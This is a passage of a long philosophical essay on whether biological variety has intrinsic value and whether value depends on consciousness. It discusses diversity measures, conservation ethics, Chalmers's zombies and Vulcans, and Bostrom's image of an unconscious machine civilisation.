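The mixed group is more than a hundred times as diverse as the beetles, which seems much closer to what people mean by variety. But the fern adds about three times as much diversity as the whale, even though the whale is the only one of the four that most people are sure is conscious. Removing the fern shortens the tree by 1.9 billion years, while removing the whale shortens it by 0.6 billion.

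*Functional diversity* is the variety of things that organisms do. A fern makes sugar from sunlight, a fungus rots wood, and a whale eats krill and fertilises the sea with its dung. One measure, from the statistician C. R. Rao, is the average difference between two individuals picked at random:

$$Q=\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j,$$

where $d_{ij}$ runs from 0, for species that do the same things, to 1. If the beetles differ from one another by 0.1 and the mixed group by 1, the scores are 0.075 and 0.75. Someone has to choose the $d$s, of course. Swifts and swallows are only distantly related but catch insects in the air in much the same way, so they count as nearly the same or quite different depending on whether the biologist is interested in feeding or ancestry.

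All four measures leave out how much life there is. A species with fifty members in a zoo adds as much to richness as one with fifty million in the wild. The Conversation's *Is an ethic of biodiversity enough?* argues that preserving species is not enough without abundant populations. An extreme case is the biologist Michael Soulé's hope that zoos might eventually keep many large mammals and birds as frozen sperm, eggs and embryos. Such a freezer could contain the variety of a savanna, but hardly anybody would accept it as a substitute for one.

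### Why variety might be good in itself

In *What is Conservation Biology?*, Soulé (1985) set out the principles of a new science, including ethical ones. He wrote that diversity of organisms, ecological complexity and evolution are good, and that biotic diversity has intrinsic value whatever its usefulness. He admitted that nobody can test or prove that diversity of organisms is good, but he speculated about why people believe it. Humans generally enjoy variety, he suggested, perhaps because they spent millions of years as hunter-gatherers who depended on many habitats. This explanation is plausible, but like Street's account of our moral judgements, it would explain the belief equally well if the belief were false.

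Soulé's postulates are about variety, but when he explains the last one he talks about species instead. He says each species has "a value neither conferred nor revocable", which comes from its long evolutionary heritage and potential, or even from the mere fact that it exists. A species that somebody made last week would have this value if existing is enough, but almost none of it if heritage is what counts. Soulé thinks natural extinction is neutral or even good, because better-adapted species take over and new species evolve to replace those lost. He thinks only "untimely" extinctions are bad, by which he mostly means the ones we cause.

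In *Duties to Endangered Species* (Rolston, 1985), the philosopher Holmes Rolston compares people who value other species only for human purposes to a nation that justifies its whole foreign policy by national self-interest. He thinks of a species as a living lineage that individuals carry for a while and pass on. In *Species, the value of*, he calls species good in their own right and describes shutting down the stream of life that has produced them for several billion years as the most destructive event possible. This view gives a reason to save each species and to keep evolution going, but no special reason to want a large number of species, except that evolution tends to produce them.

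A species would have a stronger claim on us if it had interests, as a person or a dog does. Lawrence Johnson has argued that species do. Sandler and Crane, in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, find several difficulties with his argument and think many of them will also affect other attempts to show that species have moral claims of their own. One general problem is that a species doesn't do anything to stay alive. Its members try to survive and breed, and natural selection favours whatever spreads among them, even a trait that eventually drives the species extinct. Smith (2016), in *The Intrinsic Value of Endangered Species*, relies on a less demanding condition than having interests. He appeals to a species' ability to flourish, which means that its organisms keep reproducing successfully and it avoids extinction. His example is the humpback chub, a Colorado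 River fish that has no obvious use and is unattractive, which the review *Endangered Species and Intrinsic Value* confirms from an internet search. Smith's account covers the chub, but it only describes what it is for a species to do well. We still have to ask why that is good, since rust can also do well on a car.

J. Baird Callicott looks to the community instead. He developed the land ethic of the American forester Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by whether they tend to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of plants, animals, soil and water. This protects a species because of its place in the community, so it may justify killing deer to save a hillside. (On species taken one at a time, Callicott was cautious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity*, he concluded in 1986 that there was no easy argument for their value except a moral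 one.)

A community can be healthy without much variety, however. A salt marsh may consist mostly of one kind of grass and be in perfect health, and adding fifty species might ruin it. Morrow argues more generally that biodiversity is a property of a community, like the mixture of ages in a town, and that having duties to the people of a town doesn't imply having a duty to its age structure. We might still have to protect variety for the community's sake, but many species do the same job as others, and ecosystems often survive losing some of them. So the land ethic supports preserving natural history, such as the kind of marsh that grew up in a particular place, more than it supports preserving variety as such.

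The plainest statement that variety has final value comes from the platform that the philosophers Arne Naess and George Sessions drew up for the deep ecology movement in 1984. They wrote that the flourishing of human and nonhuman life has value in itself, and that the richness and diversity of life forms contribute to this value and are also values in themselves. This last claim commits them to the view that the planet with a million species is better, even if its organisms flourish no more than the algae do. They gave no reasons for these claims, so that Buddhists, Christians and atheists could all sign the platform for reasons of their own.

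Governments did something similar in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, whose preamble declares them "conscious of the intrinsic value of biological diversity". It then lists nine other values, from ecological to aesthetic, that belong to biological diversity "and its components". Taken literally, this means that variety has intrinsic value while tigers and orchids, which are components, have only the other nine, though the diplomats probably didn't intend that. Ten years earlier, the United Nations General Assembly had favoured each species instead, declaring in its World Charter for Nature that every form of life is unique and deserves respect regardless of its worth to man. Brennan and Lo point out in *Biodiversity* that the Convention has encouraged both projects that protect biodiversity for its own sake and projects that try to make its use sustainable. The Convention is good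 evidence of what governments were willing to sign, but only about as good as the platform as evidence that variety has intrinsic value.

### Four awkward cases

Ordinary examples such as the tiger don't help to choose between these views, because a tiger's extinction would reduce variety, end a species and cut short a long history all at once. These four cases separate them:

| Case | If variety matters | If each species matters | If natural history matters |
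|---|---|---|---|
| A parasite dies out | A loss | A loss | A loss, at least if people cause it |
| A microbe that nobody would ever have found dies out | A very small loss | As great a loss as any other species | A loss, at least if people cause it |
| Engineers make a thousand new species | A gain, whose size depends on the measure | A thousand gains, if existing is enough | Little or no gain |
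| An invader raises the local count | A local gain, but a global loss if a native species dies out | A loss if a native species dies out | Usually a loss |

The Guinea worm is a parasite that grows up to a metre long inside a person and comes out through a painful blister. It infected about 3.5 million people a year in the mid-1980s, and health workers have reduced that to fewer than twenty. Hardly anyone would stop them from eradicating the worm. Similarly, Lilly-Marlene Russow used the malarial mosquito in a 1981 essay to show that other concerns can override the value of a species. Even Naess and Sessions allow people to reduce diversity to satisfy vital needs.

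But the worm's species may have some value that the harm to its victims outweighs, or it may have none, and the harm makes it hard to tell which. A parasite that hurts nobody is a better test. When conservationists took the last wild California condors into captivity in the 1980s, they treated the birds for lice, and a species of louse that lived only on condors probably died out as a result. Few people have grieved for it, but anyone who thinks each species is valuable has to say that they should have, at least a little. Soulé suggests that perhaps most animal species depend on one particular host, if we include the insects that eat plants, so anyone who leaves parasites out is leaving out a large part of the variety of life.

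A species of bacterium in the rock beneath the Pacific might die out a thousand years before anybody could drill that far, without ever having had any use or beauty for anyone. If its extinction would be a loss, some value in nature is independent of us. But it is hard to feel much about that extinction, and giving every species equal value has an alarming result. Some biologists estimate that there are as many as a trillion species of microbe, compared with about 6,500 of mammal. Microbes would then outweigh mammals so heavily that losing every mammal would barely change the total value, much as the unseen canyons outweighed people in Kahane's argument. Bacteria also swap genes across species, so the boundaries between their species are partly a matter of convention, which makes species an odd basis for value that is supposed to be independent of us.

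Suppose a laboratory turns a common beetle into a thousand new species, each a slightly different shade of green and unable to breed with the others. Richness rises by a thousand, but phylogenetic diversity barely changes. If the new species are ten years old, their branches add up to ten thousand years, compared with 40 million in the example of the four beetles. Measured by richness alone, exchanging the last whales for these beetles would be a large gain. Nearly everyone would refuse, so nearly everyone values something besides the number of species.

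It is less clear why we would refuse to give up whales. The reason might be that they are conscious, so we should ask about ferns too. Many people would also refuse to give up a fern lineage hundreds of millions of years old for a thousand green beetles. That could be because the fern is so different from everything else or because it is so old. Engineers could in principle separate these reasons by making an organism with an entirely new chemistry, which would add greatly to functional diversity but have no natural history. It would be fascinating, and adding it to everything that already exists might make the world better. Anyone who agrees values difference, while a person who would consider the organism worthless until it had evolved for a few million years values history.

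Attempts to bring back extinct animals raise the same question. In 2025 Colossal Biosciences presented three pups as dire wolves, though they were grey wolves with 20 gene edits. Even perfect copies would restore only the number of species and perhaps the dire wolf's ecological role, because the lineage ended more than 10,000 years ago and no laboratory can resume it.

New Zealand has roughly 2,000 native plant species and about as many foreign ones that now grow wild there. Only a handful of the natives have died out, so the country has about twice as many plant species as it did before Europeans arrived. The foreign plants already grew elsewhere, though, so the number of plant species in the world hasn't increased. Suppose two islands have ten species each, with none in common, and ships carry every species to both islands. If competition then wipes out four of the species on both islands,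 each island will have sixteen species instead of ten, but the total will have fallen from twenty to sixteen.

Soulé observed the same thing in gardens. Many cities have more kinds of tree than the habitats they replaced, but the roses, bougainvilleas and eucalyptus are much the same in Sydney, Athens and San Diego. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Environmental Ethics* notes that adding farms to a desert also raises local diversity. Someone who values variety can explain what is wrong with these changes by counting species globally. But suppose an invasive species spreads across an island without driving any others extinct, so the global count stays the same. Many conservationists would still want to remove it, and variety can't be their reason. They seem to want the island to keep the character its history gave it.

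### Beauty and use

Perhaps species matter only because we admire or need them. In "Why Do Species Matter?", Russow says she thinks we have misunderstood our admiration. One of her examples is the Baltimore and Bullock's orioles, American birds that ornithologists merged into one species in the 1970s and separated again in 1995. Both decisions changed the number of species without affecting any bird.

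The snail darter is a better-known example. In 1978 this small fish from Tennessee stopped the construction of a dam, because the US Supreme Court ruled that the law protected its species. In 2025 biologists led by Thomas Near at Yale concluded that it had never been a separate species, only a population of another darter. If they are right and each species has value of its own, everyone involved was mistaken about how much was at stake, although the fish were exactly as they seemed. That is a strange result. (A defender of natural history has less trouble with it, since the population still had a history of its own, if a shorter one.)

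Russow answers that we value the beauty of individuals. We admire the tigers we meet, not the species *Panthera tigris*, and a rare animal seems more valuable because we have fewer chances to see one. Jay Odenbaugh and Levi Tenen disagree in *Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (Blog of the APA, 2023). Suppose you are as likely to glimpse a wolverine, which is elusive but not endangered, as an animal of some endangered species. Russow's explanation makes the two equally special, but Odenbaugh and Tenen think the endangered animal still matters more. They also argue that a whole can be beautiful in ways its parts aren't, like a murmuration of starlings or a piece of music. Nobody can see a whole species at once, but the same is true of the Moon, which is still beautiful.

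Odenbaugh and Tenen are probably right about starlings. A species is a harder case, because its members are scattered over continents and centuries and mostly have nothing to do with one another, unlike the notes of a symphony, which a composer puts in order. The beauty of a species may be more like the beauty of everything ever painted in blue. Even if Odenbaugh and Tenen are right that species can be beautiful to somebody who watches with the right kind of attention, they haven't shown that a species has value on a planet where nobody is watching.

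Elliott Sober also turned to beauty, in a 1986 paper, after rejecting the usual arguments for saving species that have no known use. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 43 Summary*, he thought it a mistake to argue from uses we might discover one day, to claim that each extinction leads us towards disaster, or to treat the wild as better than the tame. He found a closer parallel in art. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 43 Self Quiz*, environmentalists and art lovers share an interest in rarity, a concern for preserving context, and an attachment to objects that goes beyond the experiences they provide. For example, somebody who loves a Vermeer doesn't want a perfect fake, even if she would never notice the difference.

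This is a better defence of natural history than it may seem. If forgeries are worth less than originals because of where they came from, a forest that grew by itself can be worth more than an identical one that a company planted. Beauty gives much less protection to species that nobody admires. Hettinger (2010), in *Animal Beauty, Ethics, and Environmental Preservation*, accepts that beauty leads us to treat animals differently and defends this on the grounds that beauty is an important value. He may be right, but we would still need another reason to save the humpback chub and the condor louse.

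Usefulness gives us a reason to protect even species with no known use, because nobody knows which ones will turn out to be useful. Sober objects that ignorance isn't a reason for anything. If we know nothing about a beetle, it could as easily spread a disease as provide a cure. Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, replies that such arguments rest on probability. Some plants and microbes that once seemed useless have given us medicines, and this is evidence about the ones nobody has tested. If one unknown species in a million would lead to a drug worth a billion dollars, each is worth a thousand dollars on average, minus the average harm such species do.

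Economists call the benefit of keeping such possibilities open *option value*. It comes more from variety than from any one species, because we don't know what we will need, and a large, representative collection is the best protection against that uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to the 1970s and quotes the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which in 1980 described preserving diversity as insurance and investment. Paul and Anne Ehrlich compared species to the rivets in an aeroplane's wing. The wing may hold without a few rivets, but nobody knows how many it can lose. Morrow is more sceptical about insurance than most conservationists, because many species are interchangeable, and an ecosystem that loses important ones may turn from prairie into forest instead of collapsing. She doesn't deny that many species are useful, but she doesn't think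 the evidence shows we need anything like the present number.

Species can also be useful by changing what people want. For example, someone who goes into a forest for timber may come to care about its owls. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar's *Biodiversity and Environmental Philosophy* (2005) rejects the usual arguments from intrinsic value and bases conservation on this "transformative value".

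If all value in nature is of these kinds, variety would still matter a good deal as insurance, especially the variety that phylogenetic diversity measures, since distant relatives are more likely to contain different chemicals. But useful engineered species would be just as good as natural ones, and possibly better. Natural history would matter mainly for its beauty. The claim that every species is valuable would be false, because the Guinea worm is neither useful nor beautiful, and an undiscovered microbe has had no chance to be either.

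On the two planets with no consciousness, nothing is of use to anyone. Any beauty the million species have is unseen, and by 1912 Moore had given up the view that unseen beauty has value. That leaves only the judgement that a million kinds of living thing are better than one. Many people feel this, though probably less strongly once they picture the million species as slimes that differ mainly in their enzymes.

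### Maier and Santana

Donald Maier wrote *What's So Good About Biodiversity?* (Maier, 2012), which his publisher calls the only comprehensive dissent from the view that biodiversity is good. He attacks arguments for both the intrinsic and the instrumental value of biodiversity. He thinks intrinsic value belongs to things, and variety is a feature of a collection, not a thing. Morrow answers that only some kinds of intrinsic value are restricted to things. We can value beauty for its own sake, even though beauty is also a feature.

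Maier objects to option value on the grounds that an economist would need to know how reliable the supply is, how much risk people will bear and how much they would pay, and nobody has these figures for biodiversity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that he is thinking of one resource at a time. We don't need to price a future drug to value having many places to look for it, and if we care about future generations, we have a reason to keep those places now. This answers the objection that option value makes no sense without prices, but a government choosing between a forest and a hospital will still want rough figures.

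In his most interesting argument, Maier suggests that we do those future generations no harm by leaving them fewer species. His reason is that people's values depend on the world they grow up in, so people who grow up among fewer species will be content with fewer. Morrow points out that the argument works equally well in reverse, since people who grew up with abundant wildlife would value that. At best, it shows that future generations will accept whatever we leave them. A simpler reply is that children raised without music might never miss it but would still have lost something. But this reply is about what people would enjoy, so it gives Maier no reason to think that variety is good where there are no people.

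Santana (2014), in *Save the planet*, makes a more drastic proposal, that conservationists stop using the concept of biodiversity. Some philosophers treat it as a bundle of separate properties, such as numbers of species and differences between them, that tend to go together. Santana argues that these properties aren't correlated closely enough to be measured as a bundle. The meadows and the beetles illustrate the problem. Maximising richness would keep the three rare insects, but maximising effective species might not. Maximising phylogenetic diversity would sacrifice most of the beetles to save one fern. Widening the definition to all variation at every level, from genes to ecosystems, doesn't help, because biodiversity then "in effect becomes all of biology," as Sarkar complains in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology*.

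Morrow rightly replies that the number of species is a clear enough idea for us to ask whether it has value, but the example of the thousand green beetles suggests that most people value something else. The measures that come closer to what they value conflict with one another. Santana's argument is strongest against the view that variety is a single good and that more of it is always better. It doesn't weaken the case for saving the chub because it is a species, or a marsh because it has been there since the last ice age.

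### What people believe about nature's value

Many conservationists think that nature has value for its own sake. Chris Sandbrook and colleagues surveyed 9,264 conservationists in 149 countries and reported in 2019 that they did not divide neatly into those who would protect nature for its own sake and those who would protect it for people. Jeremy Bruskotter and colleagues surveyed members of the American public and reported in 2015 that a large majority of respondents attributed intrinsic value to nature.

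These surveys are weak evidence about variety. Someone who thinks wolves matter because they can suffer will agree that nature has value of its own, and so will someone who thinks God made every creature for a purpose, but neither has said whether a million species are better than one. People may also agree because disagreeing sounds unkind.

Morrow nevertheless builds an argument on such beliefs. She says many people, including conservation biologists, sincerely think biodiversity has intrinsic value. She cites survey data for the biologists, but relies partly on conversations with acquaintances and undergraduates for everyone else. She argues that if many people sincerely value something for its own sake, we should act as if it has intrinsic value unless doing so is objectionable. Valuing variety seems admirable to her, and she thinks leaving it out of public decisions would be unfair to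 those who value it, since those decisions take account of national symbols and financial interests. She compares leaving out a value because it is hard to weigh with throwing away votes to make counting easier.

Morrow also argues from caution that ignoring biodiversity would be a moral mistake if it has intrinsic value, while protecting it would only waste some money if it has none. This understates the harm of protecting something valueless. The money could have bought mosquito nets, and letting children die of malaria to save a beetle species that has no value would also be a moral mistake. Morrow accepts that conservationists should consider practical costs, so her argument supports giving biodiversity some weight but doesn't show how much.

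Her claim is also deliberately modest. She defends only "weak" intrinsic value, which is any value that isn't instrumental. She lets it cover whatever is "valuable or valued" in that way, so that people can accept it without first agreeing about what value is. She distinguishes it from two stronger kinds. One gives its owner moral standing, as a person has, and she doubts that biodiversity could have that, since it isn't sentient or even alive. The other is the kind Moore believed in, which states of affairs have objectively, whatever anyone thinks.

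This works well for a planning meeting, where everyone present can value things, but comparing the two planets requires a more definite answer. If some things are valuable whether or not anyone values them, the million species might be among them, but we can't find out by surveying people on Earth. If things are valuable only because someone values them, the million species get all their value from people who will never see them.

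## Whether value depends on consciousness

A drought on the planet with a million species could kill half its plants, and nobody there would feel anything. Someone who thinks this wouldn't matter, because nothing on the planet is conscious, could be relying on any of three claims:

- *Consciousness is good.* Having experiences is valuable in itself.
- *Welfare needs consciousness.* Nothing can benefit or harm a being that isn't conscious.
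- *Value needs consciousness.* Nothing has any value unless some conscious being exists.

Many people accept all three, but a person can hold any one of them without the others. For example, a gardener might think it wonderful in itself that anything in the universe has experiences, and still believe that drought harms an oak and that an ancient forest would be valuable in a universe without minds.

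The philosopher Andrew Lee (2018), in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, favours the view that merely having experiences is neither good nor bad, though particular experiences may be either. *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (Lee, 2025) argues that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, a being whose life can go well or badly. Someone could accept both papers and also Moore's early view that unseen mountains have value. She would then believe that welfare needs consciousness, but not that consciousness is valuable in itself or that all value depends on it.

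Someone might think that things have value only because conscious beings value them, so a universe without such beings would contain nothing of value. They could still think that drought harms oaks, whether or not anyone cares. They also needn't value consciousness for its own sake, even though they think all value depends on it.

If welfare requires consciousness, the drought harms nobody. It could still be bad if some things are good or bad without being good or bad *for* anybody. Moore thought some things are, and so does anyone who thinks the planet with a million species is better than the planet with one.

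### Is anything good for a plant?

Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) argues that welfare requires consciousness. Kicking a stone along the road does not go against its interests, because it has none, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it would suffer. In a line that Chalmers quotes in *Sentience and Moral Status*, Singer calls the capacity for suffering and enjoyment a prerequisite for having any interests. If he is right, plants, like stones, have no interests.

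Joel Feinberg had reached a similar conclusion in a 1974 essay about rights. He thought that interests are made up of desires and aims, which require at least some simple awareness. People say that plants need water, but they also say that cars need oil, and when a car breaks down for lack of oil, the loss is the owner's. Feinberg thought that a plant's needs depend on human purposes too, so a lawn is doing well if it does what people want from a lawn. He also denied that species have interests, because only their members can want anything.

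The comparison with cars works for lawns but not for wild trees. A pine on an unvisited island grows towards the light and seals wounds in its bark, and it doesn't do so for any human purpose. Kenneth Goodpaster pointed to such tendencies in 1978 to argue that trees have an interest in staying alive. Paul Taylor, in a 1981 essay and a later book, held that every organism has a good of its own, because its activities are directed at surviving and reproducing. He distinguished what someone takes an interest in from what is in her interest. Exercise can be in a man's interest even if he doesn't care about it, so perhaps water can be in a pine's interest even though the pine doesn't care about anything.

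But the man who hates exercise cares about other things that exercise helps him get, such as being able to climb the stairs at seventy, while a pine will never care about anything. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain’t All That*, describes a common compromise, on which a plant or a machine may have a welfare, but not a welfare *for itself*. Drought certainly leaves a pine in worse condition by the standards of pines. The ethical question is whether this gives anyone a reason to water it for its own sake, and we can't answer that with botany.

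Goodpaster also argued that sentience seems to have evolved because it helps animals avoid threats to their lives, so it is odd to treat pain as important and the life it protects as unimportant. This argument is weak. Parental love probably evolved because it helped genes spread, but it doesn't follow that the genes matter more than the love.

Machines are also awkward for Taylor. He thought a machine has no good of its own because its goals come from the people who made it. But the machines in the unconscious machine world could repair and copy themselves for a million years after their makers had died. By then a machine's activities would be directed at surviving and reproducing much as a pine's are, and the only remaining difference would be their ancestry. Taylor's followers could accept that such machines have a good of their own. Some philosophers, including Delon, would welcome this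 conclusion. Delon argues in *Agential value* that things can be positive or negative for a being that isn't sentient, and that such a being would have moral status. Others will take this conclusion as a reason to doubt that pines have a good of their own in any sense that matters.

Routley might have called the argument against plants another kind of chauvinism. If it is unfair to discount a pig because it isn't human, it may also be unfair to discount a pine because it isn't conscious. Lee replies in *Speciesism and Sentientism* (2022) that the cases differ, because some nonhuman animals clearly have interests, while nothing without consciousness clearly does. A farmer who ignores a pig's pain therefore ignores an interest that nobody can reasonably deny, but a pine may have no interests for a logger to ignore. That seems right to me, although it shows only that discounting plants isn't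 obviously a prejudice.

### Zombies and Vulcans

A plant differs from a person in many ways besides lacking consciousness. To find out what consciousness itself contributes, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines beings who differ from us in as little else as possible. A *philosophical zombie* behaves just as a person does and may even have an identical brain, but has no experiences. A *philosophical Vulcan*, named after Mr Spock's people in *Star Trek*, consciously perceives, thinks and acts but never feels pleasure, pain or any emotion. (The Vulcans on television do have feelings, which they have learned to control.)

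Chalmers then imagines a runaway trolley that will kill whoever is on one of two tracks, and asks whom to save. He sets aside how useful the victims might be to others.

| Choice | Chalmers's judgement |
|---|---|
| One human or one zombie | Save the human |
| One human or five zombies | Save the human, with less confidence |
| One chicken or a planet of zombies | Unclear, but in practice he would save the zombies |
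| One human or five Vulcans | Save the Vulcans |
| One Vulcan or an hour's drive | Save the Vulcan, since killing it would be monstrous |

He would save the planet of zombies partly because he might be wrong about them. If there is a probability $p$ that each zombie matters as much as a chicken, $N$ zombies are worth saving once

$$pN>1.$$

If there is a one in a thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens, a thousand zombies have the same expected value as one chicken. For a planet of eight billion zombies, a chance of about one in eight billion would be enough. But by the same calculation, we should save a planet of eight billion alarm clocks rather than the chicken if we gave the clocks a slightly greater chance of mattering than that, so the result depends mostly on the size of the population. Chalmers also offers a better reason for hesitating, which is that zombies may be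 intelligent, rational agents with goals, and these features might count for something without experience. He adds that if a tree can matter for its own sake, a zombie presumably can too.

Vulcans are a problem for Singer because his principle implies that they have no interests. Chalmers supports his judgement that Vulcans matter with an argument about people whose feelings are extremely faint. If these people matter as much as anyone else, it would be strange if Vulcans, who differ from them only slightly, did not matter at all. If they matter much less, then a person with a narrow emotional range matters less than a person with a wide one, a view Chalmers calls monstrous.

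This is a good argument against Singer, but it could also be used against Chalmers. We can imagine a series of people, each less conscious than the one before, until the last has almost no consciousness. If that last person matters fully, why should a zombie who is so similar not matter? Chalmers could answer that consciousness is either present or absent, with nothing in between, or that a being's importance decreases with its consciousness. He leans towards something like the second answer when he suggests that any kind of consciousness gives a being some moral status, while conscious thought gives it full status.

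Critics have tried to show that Vulcans don't matter because they can't want anything. On some theories, to want something is partly to expect to feel pleased when one gets it. Declan Smithies uses Warren Quinn's case of Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees without wanting to hear the news or enjoying the sound. Radioman seems to have no reason to do this, and Smithies thinks that nobody without feelings has reasons to act. Chalmers replies that Vulcans are different from Radioman, because a Vulcan scientist works on her research because she thinks it is important. Chalmers also cites neuroscientists who find that separate systems in the brain control wanting and liking, and that each can operate without the other.

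Smithies's other example is harder for Chalmers. A blob on the ocean floor occasionally experiences brightness and never experiences anything else. It is conscious, but it's hard to see how anyone could benefit it. Smithies says the blob has no moral status, while Chalmers is inclined to give it a little but isn't sure. If Smithies is right, being conscious isn't enough to have a welfare, though it could still be necessary.

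Even if nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for her, she may still matter. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) argues that lacking such goods may itself be bad for a Vulcan, compared with the life she could have had, and that we would have strong moral reasons to give her feelings if we could. Nobody thinks a stone is missing out in this way. The difference suggests that a Vulcan counts as somebody even if she has never felt anything, which fits Andrew Lee's view that consciousness makes a being a welfare subject but is not good in itself.

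Beings like the Vulcans may one day exist. Chalmers thinks almost every conscious animal probably has feelings, because feelings seem to be among the oldest kinds of experience. But AI developers know much more about building perception and reasoning into machines than about building in anything like emotion, so he considers it a serious possibility that conscious AI will arrive before AI that can suffer or enjoy itself. A universe of such machines would contain consciousness, but by Singer's principle it would contain no interests, just like a world of unconscious machines. For Chalmers, it could be full of beings who matter about as much as we do.

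### A Disneyland with no children

Nick Bostrom gives the best-known description of the unconscious machine world in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a society more advanced and intricate than anything on Earth, with economic and technological marvels but nobody to benefit from them, and compares it to a Disneyland with no children.

This world could come about without anyone wanting it. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, digital minds compete for work and find it cheaper to outsource one task after another to specialised programs, perhaps arithmetic first, then language, then planning. If consciousness depends on having all these abilities together in one mind, and the specialised programs do the work just as well without being conscious, competition will favour the minds that have outsourced the most. Eventually there may be no minds left, only programs that trade with one another.

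Each of the three claims gives a different reason to regret this. If consciousness is good, the society lacks something good, though its theorems and telescopes may still be worth having. If welfare requires consciousness, nobody in the society is better or worse off for its marvels, though someone could still find it magnificent, as Moore's unseen mountains were. The society is worth nothing only if all value requires consciousness.

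Bostrom's comparison makes the last of these judgements seem more obvious than it is. People build amusement parks for visitors, so an empty one fails at its purpose. A redwood forest with no children in it doesn't seem like a waste. The machines might be more like the forest, since by then nothing they built would be for anyone.

In Uriah Kriegel's version of a thought experiment by Charles Siewert, which Levy describes, God offers to make your life go astonishingly well. You will achieve everything you want, including writing books and music that make you famous forever. In return you must undergo a *phenolectomy*, which removes all your experiences but leaves your behaviour and thinking as they were. Kriegel thinks he would gain nothing from this himself. He might accept the offer as a sacrifice so that other people could enjoy the books, but he would be just as willing to die and let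 a duplicate write them.

Kriegel's reaction is hard to combine with another common one. Robert Nozick's experience machine would give you the feeling of writing great books while you floated in a tank and wrote nothing, and most philosophers wouldn't plug themselves in. Suppose that for the author herself, a real achievement she never experiences is worth 0, and the experience of a fake one is worth 1. If value simply added up, experiencing a real achievement would be worth

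$$0+1=1,$$

no more than the fake. Most people think it is worth far more. A multiplication would fit better, because an achievement times zero experience is zero, however great the achievement. Kriegel's own suggestion is that experience "unlocks" the value that achievements and works of art hold in potential. He admits that it is hard to say what this means. But it would explain why the machines' theorems are worth nothing while nobody is conscious, and why they might become valuable the moment that somebody read them.

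Chalmers similarly thinks that knowledge and friendship can be worth more than the experiences that come with them, but only for a being to whom things mean something, and that only conscious beings meet this condition. This explains why the machines can't have a good life, but not why a cathedral they had built would be worthless, since a cathedral can be valuable without having a life.

In November 2024, Stephen Wolfram and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed machines replacing people in a podcast of more than four hours, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). According to the chapter list, they turned to extinction and "species succession" after 20 minutes, to consciousness and the preservation of value in AI systems after 23, and to the moral value of human consciousness compared with computation after 33. In MLST's description, Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens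 humanity's existence because its goals could diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears.

Wolfram and Yudkowsky had trouble agreeing on terms. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a forum post by a listener, suggests that Yudkowsky wanted Wolfram to accept that everyone's death would be bad, so that they could discuss whether it would happen. When Yudkowsky said that AI would do bad things, Wolfram would ask what "bad" meant. The listener found this frustrating and thought they could simply have judged the outcome from a human point of view. One commenter remembers Yudkowsky complaining that it was like reporting a forest fire to someone who first wanted a definition of fire.

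The complaint is fair when the aim is to predict what an AI will do, because people can work out whether an AI will kill them without a theory of value. But whether it would be a loss if machines replaced us depends on what makes things good or bad, so Wolfram's question is the right one there. Another listener's post, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), mentions Wolfram's remark that he regards the universe as smarter than he is. If sophisticated computation were what gave things value, then by Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence, storms would have about as much value as we do, and the universe would barely be worse off without us. Someone who thinks consciousness is what matters can avoid this conclusion, but only by explaining why a brain's computation comes with experience and a storm's doesn't.

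### Doubts about the importance of consciousness

Levy thinks philosophers exaggerate the importance of consciousness. He reports that his own experiences, apart from pain, seem rather faint, and that when he enjoys a John Coltrane solo, the way it feels doesn't seem to be what makes it uplifting. He also distrusts the horror Kriegel feels at the phenolectomy. The Greeks of Homer's time apparently thought glory was the greatest thing a person could win, so Achilles might have accepted God's offer for his own sake.

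Levy's main objection is that mice are almost certainly conscious, so if consciousness alone gave a being the kind of dignity that forbids anyone to sacrifice it for others, it would be wrong to trap even a few mice to save grain that many people depended on. Nor can we assume that humans matter more because their experience is richer, since nobody knows that human experience is the richest. The mantis shrimp has between 12 and 16 kinds of light-sensitive cell in its eyes, compared with our three, and its visual experience may be more complex than ours. So if we matter more than mice and shrimps, something else must explain why.

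He suggests that this is mostly *access consciousness*, which a mental state has when its information is available to the rest of the mind for reasoning, speaking and acting. A zombie could have it, because it depends on how a mind works. Some philosophers say that experience gives us dignity because it is private, but Levy's thoughts about giraffes are just as private, whether or not they feel like anything. Gwen Bradford asks us to imagine a prisoner who badly wants his children to do well and never learns that they do. He would surely be better off if he were aware of their success. Levy points out that the prisoner lacks information, so the example shows nothing about experience.

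Levy is right about the prisoner. A fairer example would send a letter with the information to two prisoners, one of whom is a zombie. Both read it, smile and tell their cellmates, but only the conscious one feels relief. The news seems to do the zombie much less good, if any. Levy may not share this judgement, but the example compares two people who differ only in experience, as he asked.

The argument from mice shows that consciousness doesn't settle how much a being matters, but consciousness may still be needed for a being to matter at all. Chalmers suggests that conscious thought brings full moral status, which would put people above mice without giving zombies any status. He notes that this would be a problem if mice turned out to have conscious thoughts. In the Greek example, if glory can benefit Achilles after his death, it benefits somebody who was once conscious and wanted it. To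 show that welfare doesn't need consciousness at all, Levy would need an example of someone who benefits despite never having been conscious.

Geoffrey Lee (2018), in *Alien subjectivity and the importance of consciousness*, supposes that an experience is just a certain kind of physical process in the brain. Aliens might have a somewhat different process that does a similar job for them. If ours counts as consciousness and theirs narrowly fails to, it is hard to see why the difference should have great moral importance. The aliens would be as attached to their process as we are to ours, and might doubt whether human beings really mattered.

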